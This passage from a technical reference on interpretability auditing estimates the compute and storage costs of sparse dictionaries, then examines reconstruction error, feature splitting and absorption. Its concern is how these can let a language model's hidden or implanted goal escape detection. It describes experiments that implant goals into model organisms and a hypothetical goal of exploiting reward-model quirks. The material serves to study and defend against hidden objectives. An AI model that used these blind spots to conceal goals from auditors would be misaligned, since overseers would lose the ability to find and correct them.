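The two 70B rows are this reference's own estimates. They assume the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B and the same numbers of features and tokens as the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The formula comes within 3% of both published estimates, but those are also calculations, so the agreement doesn't show that a real run would be this efficient.

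One real run was much slower. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. If the training made a single pass through the data, the formula gives about 19 H100-hours at half speed, a seventh of the actual time. At the actual run's efficiency, the 70B CLT would take nearly 4 million H100-hours.

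At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, the 70B CLT costs about $1.1 million at half speed and almost $8 million at the slower rate. The single-layer SAE costs about $52,000 at half speed. A large AI company can afford any of these, but few university groups could afford the CLT. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule, so training the CLT would add about 15% to that.

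The compute needed for training rises quickly when the dictionary must cover rarer concepts. A single-layer SAE with a billion features on the same 70B model would have about 33 times as many features. If the ratio of tokens to features stays the same, training compute grows from 26,000 to about 29 million H100-hours. If the number of tokens instead grows as the number of features to the power of 0.65, training takes about 8.5 million H100-hours. Both figures are for one layer, which might not be the layer where the concept is represented.

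These requirements depend on the model's width and number of layers, not directly on its parameter count. Qwen's 35B model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, has a width of 2,048, while the 27B model, which uses all of them, has a width of 5,120. Training an SAE with a given number of features therefore takes 2.5 times as much compute on a layer of the 27B model as on a layer of the 35B one. A model twice as wide as Llama 3.3 70B, with 120 layers instead of 80, would need about three times the compute for a CLT of the same size, and probably a larger dictionary too.

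Most laboratories can train small SAEs. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports that training an SAE on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, took 116 hours on A100s, the Nvidia GPU generation before the H100. Training with the same expansion factor and text took 352 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, so practical details can matter as much as the formula.

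### What sparse kernels would save

The estimates above assume dense training, which multiplies by every feature's decoder vectors even when the feature's strength is zero. Typically at most a few hundred features are active on a token, so nearly all of that work is wasted. A sparse kernel is a GPU program that looks up only the active features' vectors.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels could reduce the operations needed to train a CLT by a factor of up to L/2, or 40 for a model with 80 layers. The full factor of 40 would bring the 70B estimate down to about 2.4 × 10²² operations, or 13,500 H100-hours. They hadn't implemented this and expected moving data between GPUs to then become the bottleneck. Sparse kernels would also skip inactive features, some of which receive gradients in the usual method of training JumpReLU thresholds.

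Later projects did use sparse computation. In Draye and colleagues' library, sparse decoding was faster than dense decoding only when few enough features were active. For a dictionary 32 times the activation's width, the limit was about 100 features per token, and their Llama CLT was below that limit a third of the way through training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of dictionaries that Google trained for its Gemma 3 models. With a fixed number of features per layer, a CLT's total number of features also grows with the number of layers, so dense computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Sparse kernels made this growth roughly linear.

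They don't shrink the CLT itself. The hypothetical CLT for a 70B model has about 10 trillion parameters, over 140 times as many as the model itself. At two bytes each, storing them would fill the memory of about 250 H100s, and training would need more. This may help explain why Google trained full CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

Separate transcoders for each layer need far fewer parameters per feature than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). But Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did as well or better with the same training compute, because they needed fewer features in total. The researchers also suggest that features might share one learned transformation between each pair of layers, instead of each having its own decoder vector for every later layer.

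### Storing the activations

Researchers often run the language model once, save its activations to disk and train dictionaries on the saved copy. One activation vector for each layer and token takes

L × d × T × 2 bytes

if each number takes two bytes. For the 70B example, 80 × 8,192 × 16 billion × 2 comes to about 21 petabytes, or 21,000 terabytes, again an estimate of this reference's own. The same formula gives 19.7 terabytes for the Llama 3.2 1B run, and Draye and colleagues report about 20. A CLT learns to predict each MLP's output from its input, so saving both at full precision would double the 21 petabytes. An SAE on one layer needs only about 260 terabytes.

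A large company can store this much data. Google DeepMind (2025) saved about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, which covers many positions in models of up to 27 billion parameters. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes and used about 15% of the compute it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Draye and colleagues reduced their 20 terabytes to about 4 by storing each number in one byte and compressing the result. The rounding introduced an error of 12.5%, so an auditor looking for a faint signal might prefer to pay for more storage.

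Running the model to collect activations takes comparatively little compute. Processing 16 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, a fraction of 1% of the dense CLT estimate. But the model has to run fast enough, and all the activations have to be saved. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes doing this for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's engineers modified the software that normally serves the model to users so that it copied activations from one layer to disk. Ten machines with eight GPUs each could collect activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, and the compressed data took up about 33 terabytes.

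### The largest known dictionaries

Goodfire trained an SAE on those activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs that Goodfire had already released for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. Goodfire also published an SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, the base of many hidden-objective model organisms, with an average of 121 features active per token. Alibaba's Qwen Team released SAEs for every layer of seven of its models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

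The table lists the largest known dictionaries by number of features or by the size of the model they cover. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Model | Dictionary | Features | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | SAE, one layer | 34 million, 12 million live | – | Templeton and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT, all layers | 30 million in total | about 16 billion | Ameisen and colleagues |
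| GPT-4 | SAE, one layer | 16 million | 40 billion | Gao and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | SAEs, all layers | up to 1 million at four layers, up to 256,000 elsewhere | – | McDougall and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT, all layers | 1 million in total | 300 million | Draye and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SAEs, all layers | up to 128,000 per layer | – | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SAEs, all layers | 80,000 per layer | – | *Qwen-Scope* |
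| Llama 3.3 70B | SAE, layer 50 | – | – | Goodfire |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | two SAEs | – | – | Goodfire |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1T) | SAE, one layer | – | 3 billion | Goodfire |

Developers trained the largest dictionaries on their own commercial models from 2023 and 2024. Anthropic has since used an SAE on a much newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can run their own audits on open-weight models, but the dictionaries with known sizes for those models are far smaller. Qwen-Scope gives its 27-billion-parameter model 80,000 features per layer, and its SAEs have very few dead features. By the frequency rule, such an SAE would usually have features only for concepts that appear at least once in about 80,000 tokens, so a goal active on one token in a million would probably not get its own feature at any single layer. The 64 layers have about 5 million features in total, but many probably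 represent the same concepts at different depths.

Kimi K2 Thinking appears to be the largest open-weight model with an SAE. Kimi K3, released in 2026, is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Researchers could probably train an SAE on one of its layers with the same kind of engineering, but covering all of its layers with tens of millions of features would be a much larger project.

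### Labels and new snapshots

After a dictionary is trained, its features still need labels, which a model generates from passages of text. Draye and colleagues built a pipeline in which each GPU takes a share of the features and runs them over perhaps 10 million tokens to collect those passages.

The compute needed to label features depends on the length of the prompts. With a 2,000-token prompt for each feature, labelling 30 million features means processing 60 billion tokens. Reading text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter labeller would need about 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 4,700 H100-hours. That is under 1% of the compute needed to train the CLT densely, but about a third of the compute needed with the full saving from sparse kernels. Scoring the labels on new text would take additional compute.

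Rare features also take the most compute to label. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens will probably not fire at all in 10 million, so the labeller would have no examples to read. Finding 20 examples would take about 20 billion tokens, and running the 70B model and all 30 million encoder rows on that much text would take roughly 7,000 H100-hours. One search can collect examples for every feature, so a company could afford it. But an auditor who stops at 10 million tokens could easily leave the feature for a hidden goal without a label.

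Companies also update their models, and each update changes the activations a dictionary was trained to reconstruct. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the SAEs they had trained on the base models and trained them further on conversations in which the chat models wrote the replies. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had indicated that most features carry over, and starting from the old dictionary made training faster. If an update to the 70B model needed a tenth of the original tokens, refreshing its CLT would take about 54,000 H100-hours with dense training. A model pretrained from scratch would have different feature directions and need a new dictionary.

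Because a refreshed dictionary's features start from the old ones, an auditor searching for hidden objectives can compare the two versions and look first at the features that changed, which may be where the model's new training had its effect. But if that training introduced a goal, the old dictionary may have no feature for it. The dictionary's further training would then have to repurpose an existing feature, which is unlikely if the goal rarely appeared in the new conversations. McDougall and colleagues took their users' prompts from two public collections of ordinary chats, which probably don't contain a secret trigger.

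## Reconstruction error: what the dictionary leaves unexplained

A model can use a concept that has no feature in the dictionary. Other features may imitate part of that concept's signal, and the rest goes into the error vector:

e = x − x̂

The reconstruction error is the activation minus its reconstruction. It is a vector the same size as the activation, and it comes without labels. Circuit tracing represents it with error nodes, but an auditor who reads only a list of active features doesn't see it. If a hidden objective's signal is mostly in the error, that list can look harmless.

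### What the error can contain

Some of the error comes from concepts that are too rare to have a feature. Templeton and colleagues thought Claude 3 Sonnet probably had orders of magnitude more features than their dictionaries contained. Finding them all, in every layer, would have taken much more compute than training the model did. A concept can also lack a feature because it is rare in the SAE's training text, even if it is common when people use the model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites a case in which SAEs trained on pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chats did.

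Other parts of the error may be dense, meaning that many directions each carry a little of the signal. Suppose an activation is equally strong along 4,096 perpendicular directions and the dictionary has a feature for each. An SAE that keeps 64 features recovers 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of the squared length. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that, for signals spread randomly over many directions, the recovered share approaches zero as the number of directions grows and the number of active features stays fixed. The SAE still recovers a single strong cue in the same activation. A goal that worked like such a cue would therefore be easy for an SAE to represent, but one that slightly shifted thousands of directions would mostly end up in the error.

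Some structure may not be a sum of separate directions. For example, researchers have found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models that need at least two dimensions together. The error may also include noise, which no dictionary can compress.

The SAE adds distortions of its own. One is shrinkage, which newer designs such as JumpReLU reduce but don't remove. Google's Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, and their reconstructions are still about 10% shorter than the original activations. The encoder can also activate a poor combination of features when a better one is possible with the same dictionary.

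### How much is missing in large models

In 2024 measurements of commercial models, the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the activation variance unexplained, and GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10% of its compute when Gao and colleagues replaced activations with their autoencoder's reconstructions. An auditor who reads those features is in effect studying a much weaker model than the one in use, because the lost ability depended on information the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

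Allowing more active features per token reduces the error. By Gao and colleagues' fitted formula, going from 32 to 256 active features would lower the unexplained variance of their 16-million-feature dictionary from about 30% to 21%. But the auditor would have eight times as many features to read on every token, and the unexplained variance that would remain however large the dictionary would fall only from 20% to 17%. Gao and colleagues suggested unstructured noise as one possible reason for this remaining error.

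### Dark matter

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error directly. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each SAE they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation, which splits the error into two parts:

e = Bx + n

Bx is the part of the error that the matrix B predicts linearly from the activation x, and n is the remainder. If the SAE lacks a feature for some concept, the concept's direction is still present in x, and B can recover it because B doesn't have to be sparse. A large linear part therefore suggests that the SAE has missed features it could have learned.

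On activations not used for fitting, the matrix typically predicted about half of the variance in the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Undoing the 10% shrinkage can't explain these results, because the matrix's predictions would then point in the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between them was about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction.

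Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, and in the middle layers nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part of the error. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in those layers as dictionary size grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active features held fixed. In other layers, it shrank somewhat. Engels and colleagues extrapolated these trends to much larger dictionaries and expected some linear error to remain as well.

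Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of a dictionary's error and another on the nonlinear part, and found modest differences. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. The nonlinear SAE's features were also about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. The nonlinear part may therefore contain fewer missing features, but a language model could still label some of the features found there. Adding either part back to the reconstruction lowered the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

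A slower search for the best combination of features from the same dictionary reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAEs trained on the attention and MLP outputs that feed into the layer predicted up to about 10% of that layer's reconstruction error, so another dictionary can capture some of what one misses.

The most practical result for an auditor may be that large SAEs have trouble reconstructing mostly the same tokens as small ones, so a small SAE can show which passages a large one will reconstruct badly. But all these measurements come from models of at most 9 billion parameters, and Engels and colleagues had no implanted goals to look for. It isn't known whether a goal would fall in the part of the error that shrinks as SAEs get larger.

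### When one direction dominates the score

More recent work shows that even the size of the error can be hard to read from the usual score. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. They can make one direction account for nearly all the variance. If that direction has a share w of the variance, then

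overall unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

An SAE can score very well overall by reconstructing the dominant direction almost perfectly, even if it reconstructs everything else badly. Delisle and Tan (2026) found an extreme case in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, where SAEs trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 70B, their SAEs missed 12 to 33% of this remaining variance. The dictionaries were small, with four features per activation dimension, and were trained on five million tokens, so larger ones would probably miss less. But the gap between the two scores depends mainly on the dominant direction's share of the variance, which a larger dictionary doesn't change.

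Delisle and Tan also checked published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the overall figure. In the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, it was about 99 times the overall figure, but fell to almost exactly that figure when they left out the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. The Qwen Team had filtered out such activations during training. Many of them come from the first token, which can't carry information about the conversation that follows, so an auditor probably loses little there. An auditor would need to check the filter's effect on later tokens.

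OpenAI's figures are less exposed to this problem because Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all of Sonnet's activations by a single factor, which leaves outliers in place. If Sonnet has massive activations, its dictionaries may have left unexplained more than 35% of the variance that matters.

Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models.

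### Why a good average doesn't settle the question

The same arithmetic applies to any direction, including one that represents a goal. Suppose a dictionary explains 65% of the variance and the goal's direction accounts for 0.1%. If the SAE went from reconstructing that direction perfectly to missing it completely, the explained variance would fall from 65% to 64.9%. The missing goal would make up one part in 350 of the error, and no auditor would notice it in the total.

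A goal that is rarely active could be much stronger and still have no visible effect on the average score. Suppose it is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for 30% of the activation's squared distance from the mean on those tokens. If these tokens are otherwise typical, the goal accounts for 0.0003% of the total variance. The SAE could miss that entire 30% whenever the goal is active, and the score would still be 0.650 to three decimal places.

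Scores also vary with the kind of text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) showed this for Qwen 2.5 7B in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained an SAE on English educational web pages and tested it on other material. Then they trained a second SAE for each kind of text, with only 1,024 features, to predict the first one's error.

| Text | Unexplained by first SAE | Unexplained with second SAE added |
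|---|---|---|
| General English | 28.1% | 28.1–28.3% |
| UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% |
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% |
| Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% |

An auditor who quoted the figure for general text would be badly wrong about a goal that was active only in Russian. The second SAE halved the error on Russian text with about five more active features per token, which suggests that an SAE could learn much of what the original had missed. It made almost no difference on general text. Retraining the whole original SAE on UN debates explained more of the variance there, but reduced the variance explained on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%.

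A low reconstruction error would not prove that the features were right either. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 true features in their artificial activations equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. On real activations, their partly random SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal SAEs.

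### Finding implanted goals in the error

The second SAE in the Russian experiment shows that researchers can search the error much as they search activations. Wu and Che (2026) used this idea to look for implanted goals in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. Their main tool was a reference atlas, a dictionary trained jointly on several models and reused to describe a new model.

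The study used five open-weight chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. One atlas covered all of them except Mistral, and a second covered all except Qwen. Each atlas had 65,536 features and was trained on activations from 60% of the way through the models.

Wu and Che gave the same text to Mistral and the four reference models. The atlas turned the reference models' activations into a list of active features, and a linear map fitted on neutral text predicted Mistral's activation from that list. The error was the part of Mistral's activation that the prediction missed. They repeated this for Qwen with the other atlas. Averaged over dimensions, the unexplained share was 59% for Mistral and 73% for Qwen.

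Wu and Che then implanted three goals, each in a separate copy of Mistral and of Qwen, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. The first goal was to promote an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. The second was to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, the small circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits. The third was to insert arguments for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. Each altered model showed its goal on every audit prompt and on none of the matched control prompts.

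For each altered model, Wu and Che refitted the linear map on neutral text and trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the remaining error. For the dessert version of Mistral, this took only 17,056 tokens, of which 9,991 came from answers that displayed the goal and the rest from control answers. Wu and Che ranked the features by how much more active they were on transcripts that displayed the goal than on the controls.

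The top-ranked feature matched the implanted goal in every run, with three training seeds on each of two model families. For the dessert brand, passages that activated the top-ranked features included "signature mousse cakes". The six highest-ranked features were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on the goal's transcripts as on the controls.

Wu and Che next subtracted a weighted combination of those six features while the models wrote. At a strength of 14, the models still expressed their goals in 58.8% of answers. At 15 the rate was 5%, and at 16 it was zero. Changing the activations only while the models read the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64.

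None of the control answers showed the goals, so the intervention didn't spread them to other topics. But a model that had stopped writing sensibly would also have passed this test. Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic, and they treat this one as a diagnostic check, not a repair.

On Mistral they also compared the method with two alternatives. An ordinary SAE of the same size, trained on the altered model's own activations, ranked its first goal-related feature 12th on average. A crosscoder, which is a single dictionary trained on two models to compare them, ranked its first 9th. Both are worse than first place, but an auditor could easily read 12 features. The alternatives had slightly higher median activity ratios, at 9.7 and 10.7 against 8.5. They were trained on 400 million tokens, while the SAE on the error was trained on only a few hundred transcripts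 chosen for the audit. Some of the atlas's advantage may come from that choice of text.

### How far the atlas result carries

The experiment shows that a dictionary can leave an implanted goal's signal in its error, and that a small SAE can recover it. The dictionary was trained on other models, none of which had the goal. The closest practical parallel is an auditor whose dictionary predates a model's latest training. A goal introduced by that training could end up in the old dictionary's error, and a small SAE trained on this error might find it with much less compute than a new dictionary would need.

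However, Wu and Che's search relied on already having prompts that brought out the goal, since they ranked features by comparing those prompts with ones that didn't. The model also advocated openly, so anyone reading the transcripts could have noticed the behaviour. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would first have to find text that leads the model to act on it, and that may be the hardest part of the audit.

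There is also some doubt about what the leading features represent. A feature that fires on "mousse cakes" might track the advertisement's words rather than the goal that produced them. Suppressing the feature could stop the model from writing the brand name in either case. Running the unaltered Mistral on the same transcripts would help separate these explanations, because it would process the same words without having the goal.

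The choice of reference models matters too. If they all shared a goal, it would become part of the atlas's baseline, and the error might contain no sign of it. This could easily happen if developers trained their models on similar data or against similar reward models. But an unusual signal in the error may only mean that the reference models are too alike. In the unaltered Qwen, Wu and Che found a cluster of features about emergency powers, media suspensions and law and order. Suppressing it reduced Qwen's refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64% and left unrelated tasks almost unaffected. Nobody had planted this cluster, so there was no known answer to check it against, and Wu and Che say that an atlas built from different reference models might have accounted for it.

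All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In a much larger model, the error would have more dimensions, and more ordinary content would probably compete for the SAE's features.

### What an auditor should report

An auditor who finds no hidden objective should say which layer the dictionary covers, how the reconstruction score was calculated and which tokens were excluded. They should also report the error separately for the conversations used in the audit, for each language and setting, and for the worst-reconstructed tokens, because readers can infer little about any of these from a single average over web text.

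The auditor should then say whether anyone searched the error, and with what text. A simple check is to replace the activation with its reconstruction while a model organism runs. If the organism stops pursuing its implanted goal but otherwise behaves normally, the goal depended on something in the error. The check is inconclusive if its other abilities collapse as well, which is a real risk when the reconstruction reduces performance as much as it did in GPT-4.

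The most useful test an auditor can run is to plant several goals that differ in strength and frequency, and report which ones the whole procedure finds without prior information about them. Even if Wu and Che's three goals were a random sample of possible goals, finding all three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that misses up to 63% of possible goals. To show at the same confidence that a method misses fewer than 10%, an auditor would have to plant 29 goals and find every one.

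## Feature splitting and absorption as dictionaries grow

A larger dictionary has features for rarer concepts, but its features for common concepts also change. A concept that had one feature in a smaller dictionary may have several in a larger one, or its feature may not activate in some cases where it did before. An auditor could therefore find a goal easily in a small dictionary and miss it in a larger one, even though the larger one reconstructs activations more accurately.

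### One feature becomes several

In feature splitting, one feature breaks up into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In the smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1 million features, Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature. Two features replaced it in the 4-million-feature dictionary, and eleven in the 34-million-feature dictionary. These narrower features had directions close to the original's but represented more specific things. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest, so some of the added features represented new concepts.

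To see how splitting happens, suppose a small dictionary has one feature for San Francisco and one for bridges, and both fire on the Golden Gate Bridge. If the dictionary gains another feature, training can give it a direction that combines the other two with whatever is particular to this bridge. One feature then fires instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty, and the reconstruction improves. The same can happen with the city's other landmarks. Eventually narrower features may cover almost every mention of San Francisco, so the general feature is no longer needed. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes this outcome for punctuation, where the "punctuation mark" feature disappears and its direction remains only as a part of the directions for commas, full stops and question marks.

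Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L", in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. Both are easy to recognise, and an auditor interested in the letter could use them together.

### Absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature is still there and seems to work. In another dictionary that Chanin and colleagues studied, one feature fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The model can still spell "short", and a linear classifier can detect the S in the activation.

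The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting the "short" feature to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

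This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose 100 tokens start with S and 10 of them are "short". Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, where s represents "starts with S" and t represents what is particular to "short". The activation is s on 90 tokens and s + t on the other 10.

| | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" feature | direction s, fires on 100 tokens | direction s, fires on 90 tokens |
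| "Short" feature | direction t, fires on 10 tokens | direction s + t, fires on 10 tokens |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths (L1) | 110 | 100 |
| Number of firings (L0) | 110 | 100 |

The SAE can produce the gap by using s − t as the general feature's encoder row. The feature's score is 1 on ordinary S tokens and (s − t)·(s + t) = 0 on "short". If the L1 penalty also counts the length of each direction, as it did for Claude 3 Sonnet, the total with absorption is about 104, still less than the 110 without it. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k places for another feature.

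Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general concept in artificial data. When both concepts were at full strength, the general concept's feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1. When the general concept's strength fell to 0.75, its feature did not fire at all. Even when the narrow concept came with the general one only 95% of the time, the general feature's strength dropped to 0.67 when both were present.

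The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it omits partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed direction. The models had at most about 2 billion parameters, and the dictionaries at most about 65,000 features. The largest Sonnet dictionary is about 500 times as wide and was trained with the same kind of penalty, so it probably has absorption too.

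### How a goal could come apart

Suppose a model has learned to exploit 50 quirks of a reward model, and a small dictionary has one feature that fires whenever the model adds something to raise its score. The passages that activate this feature include recipes, film lists and statistics, an odd mixture that might make an auditor suspicious. In a larger dictionary, the feature has split into separate ones for chocolate in recipes, film recommendations and numbers with many decimal places, each with an accurate label that looks harmless.

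With absorption, the general "please the grader" feature remains but no longer fires on recipes. An auditor who found it might test it on a recipe, see zero activation and conclude that the goal doesn't affect recipes. If the auditor then suppressed the feature, the model would still add chocolate, which would seem to confirm the wrong conclusion.

The frequency rule gives a rough idea of when this could happen. Suppose the goal is active on one token in 100,000 and the 50 quirks are equally common, so each is active on one token in 5 million. A dictionary would then need about 100,000 live features to represent the general goal and about 5 million to represent the individual quirks. A dictionary between those sizes would probably represent the goal with a single feature, while the largest Sonnet dictionary, with 12 million live features, could split it. The split could happen in a smaller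 dictionary if "chocolate in recipes" also fired on innocent recipes, since that would make it more common. Anthropic's researchers worked with a group of features for reward-model biases when they traced a goal of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### When the dictionary is too small

A small dictionary has the opposite fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE without room for two correlated concepts mixes them in one feature. Suppose the SAE has a feature for concept A and no room for concept B, which is present in a fifth of the cases where A is. If the feature's direction includes an amount c of B, the average squared error is

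0.8c² + 0.2(1 − c)²

The error is 0.2 at c = 0 and falls to its minimum of 0.16 at c = 0.2, so the SAE reduces its error by making the feature less pure. In the corresponding experiment, the trained feature contained about a quarter as much of B as of A. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because B never appears without A and mixing it in doesn't make the feature fire more often. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature instead includes a negative amount of the missing one.

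The researchers measured this mixing in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features by adding 64 new features, training further and checking how much of the new directions had been present in the old ones. Mixing was much worse at 4,096 features and below, but even the widest SAEs had some. In one case, they added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192, and it came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction represented the "rel" attribute, which web pages use for these links and other purposes.

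A goal without its own feature could similarly become a faint component of features for the topics where the model pursues it. In the invented example, a recipe feature would contain a weak "please the grader" component. Its strongest examples would still all be recipes, so its label would not include the goal. This mixing wouldn't occur if the goal were equally common across all topics, because the SAE in the experiments kept independent concepts separate. These tests covered models of 1 and 2 billion parameters.

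A strong sparsity penalty can merge concepts even when there is room for all of them. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compared k separate features, all active at once, with one shared feature for the whole family. If r is the size of what distinguishes each narrow concept from the general one, the shared feature gives a lower loss when

λ > r²k / (k − 1)

The separate features incur a penalty of kλ, while the shared one incurs only λ but leaves an error of kr². In tests on artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. This kind of merging could help an auditor, since a single feature for the whole family of quirks is easier to recognise than 50 narrow ones. But it happens only when several of the narrow concepts are active together, and chocolate and film recommendations seldom are.

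### No dictionary size gives the true features

If small dictionaries merge concepts and large ones split them, an intermediate size might get them right. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

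Moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one showed that small SAEs are incomplete. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. In GPT-2 SAEs, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE mostly improved its reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new in this sense. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the 768-feature SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

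To test whether large SAEs have indivisible features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

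Sparsity explains why large SAEs learn such compounds. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which fire on a blue square. With nine features, it can have a feature for each combination, so only one fires on a blue square. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no single feature for blue. "Please the grader" and "chocolate" could combine in the same way, even if the model itself represents them separately.

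Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This advice is hard for an auditor to follow, because they can't tell which size suits an unknown goal. The experiments also didn't include very large dictionaries, though the splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that these have the problem too.

### New concepts or finer slices

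The value of a larger dictionary depends partly on how many of its added features represent new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study a case where very few of the added features might do so. A feature manifold is a concept that occupies a curve or surface in activation space, such as a circle for the days of the week, instead of a single direction. Four features are enough to reconstruct points on a circle, but SAEs with 8 or 24 features divided it into shorter arcs and achieved a slightly lower loss. A large SAE might therefore keep adding features to common manifolds instead of learning rare concepts.

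In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss that remains on a concept with n features is proportional to n^−β. A small β means that extra slices keep helping. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the number of features N. If β is smaller, then

concepts found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

and the share of features that represent distinct concepts falls towards zero as N grows. In one simulation with α = 0.5 and a single, very common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

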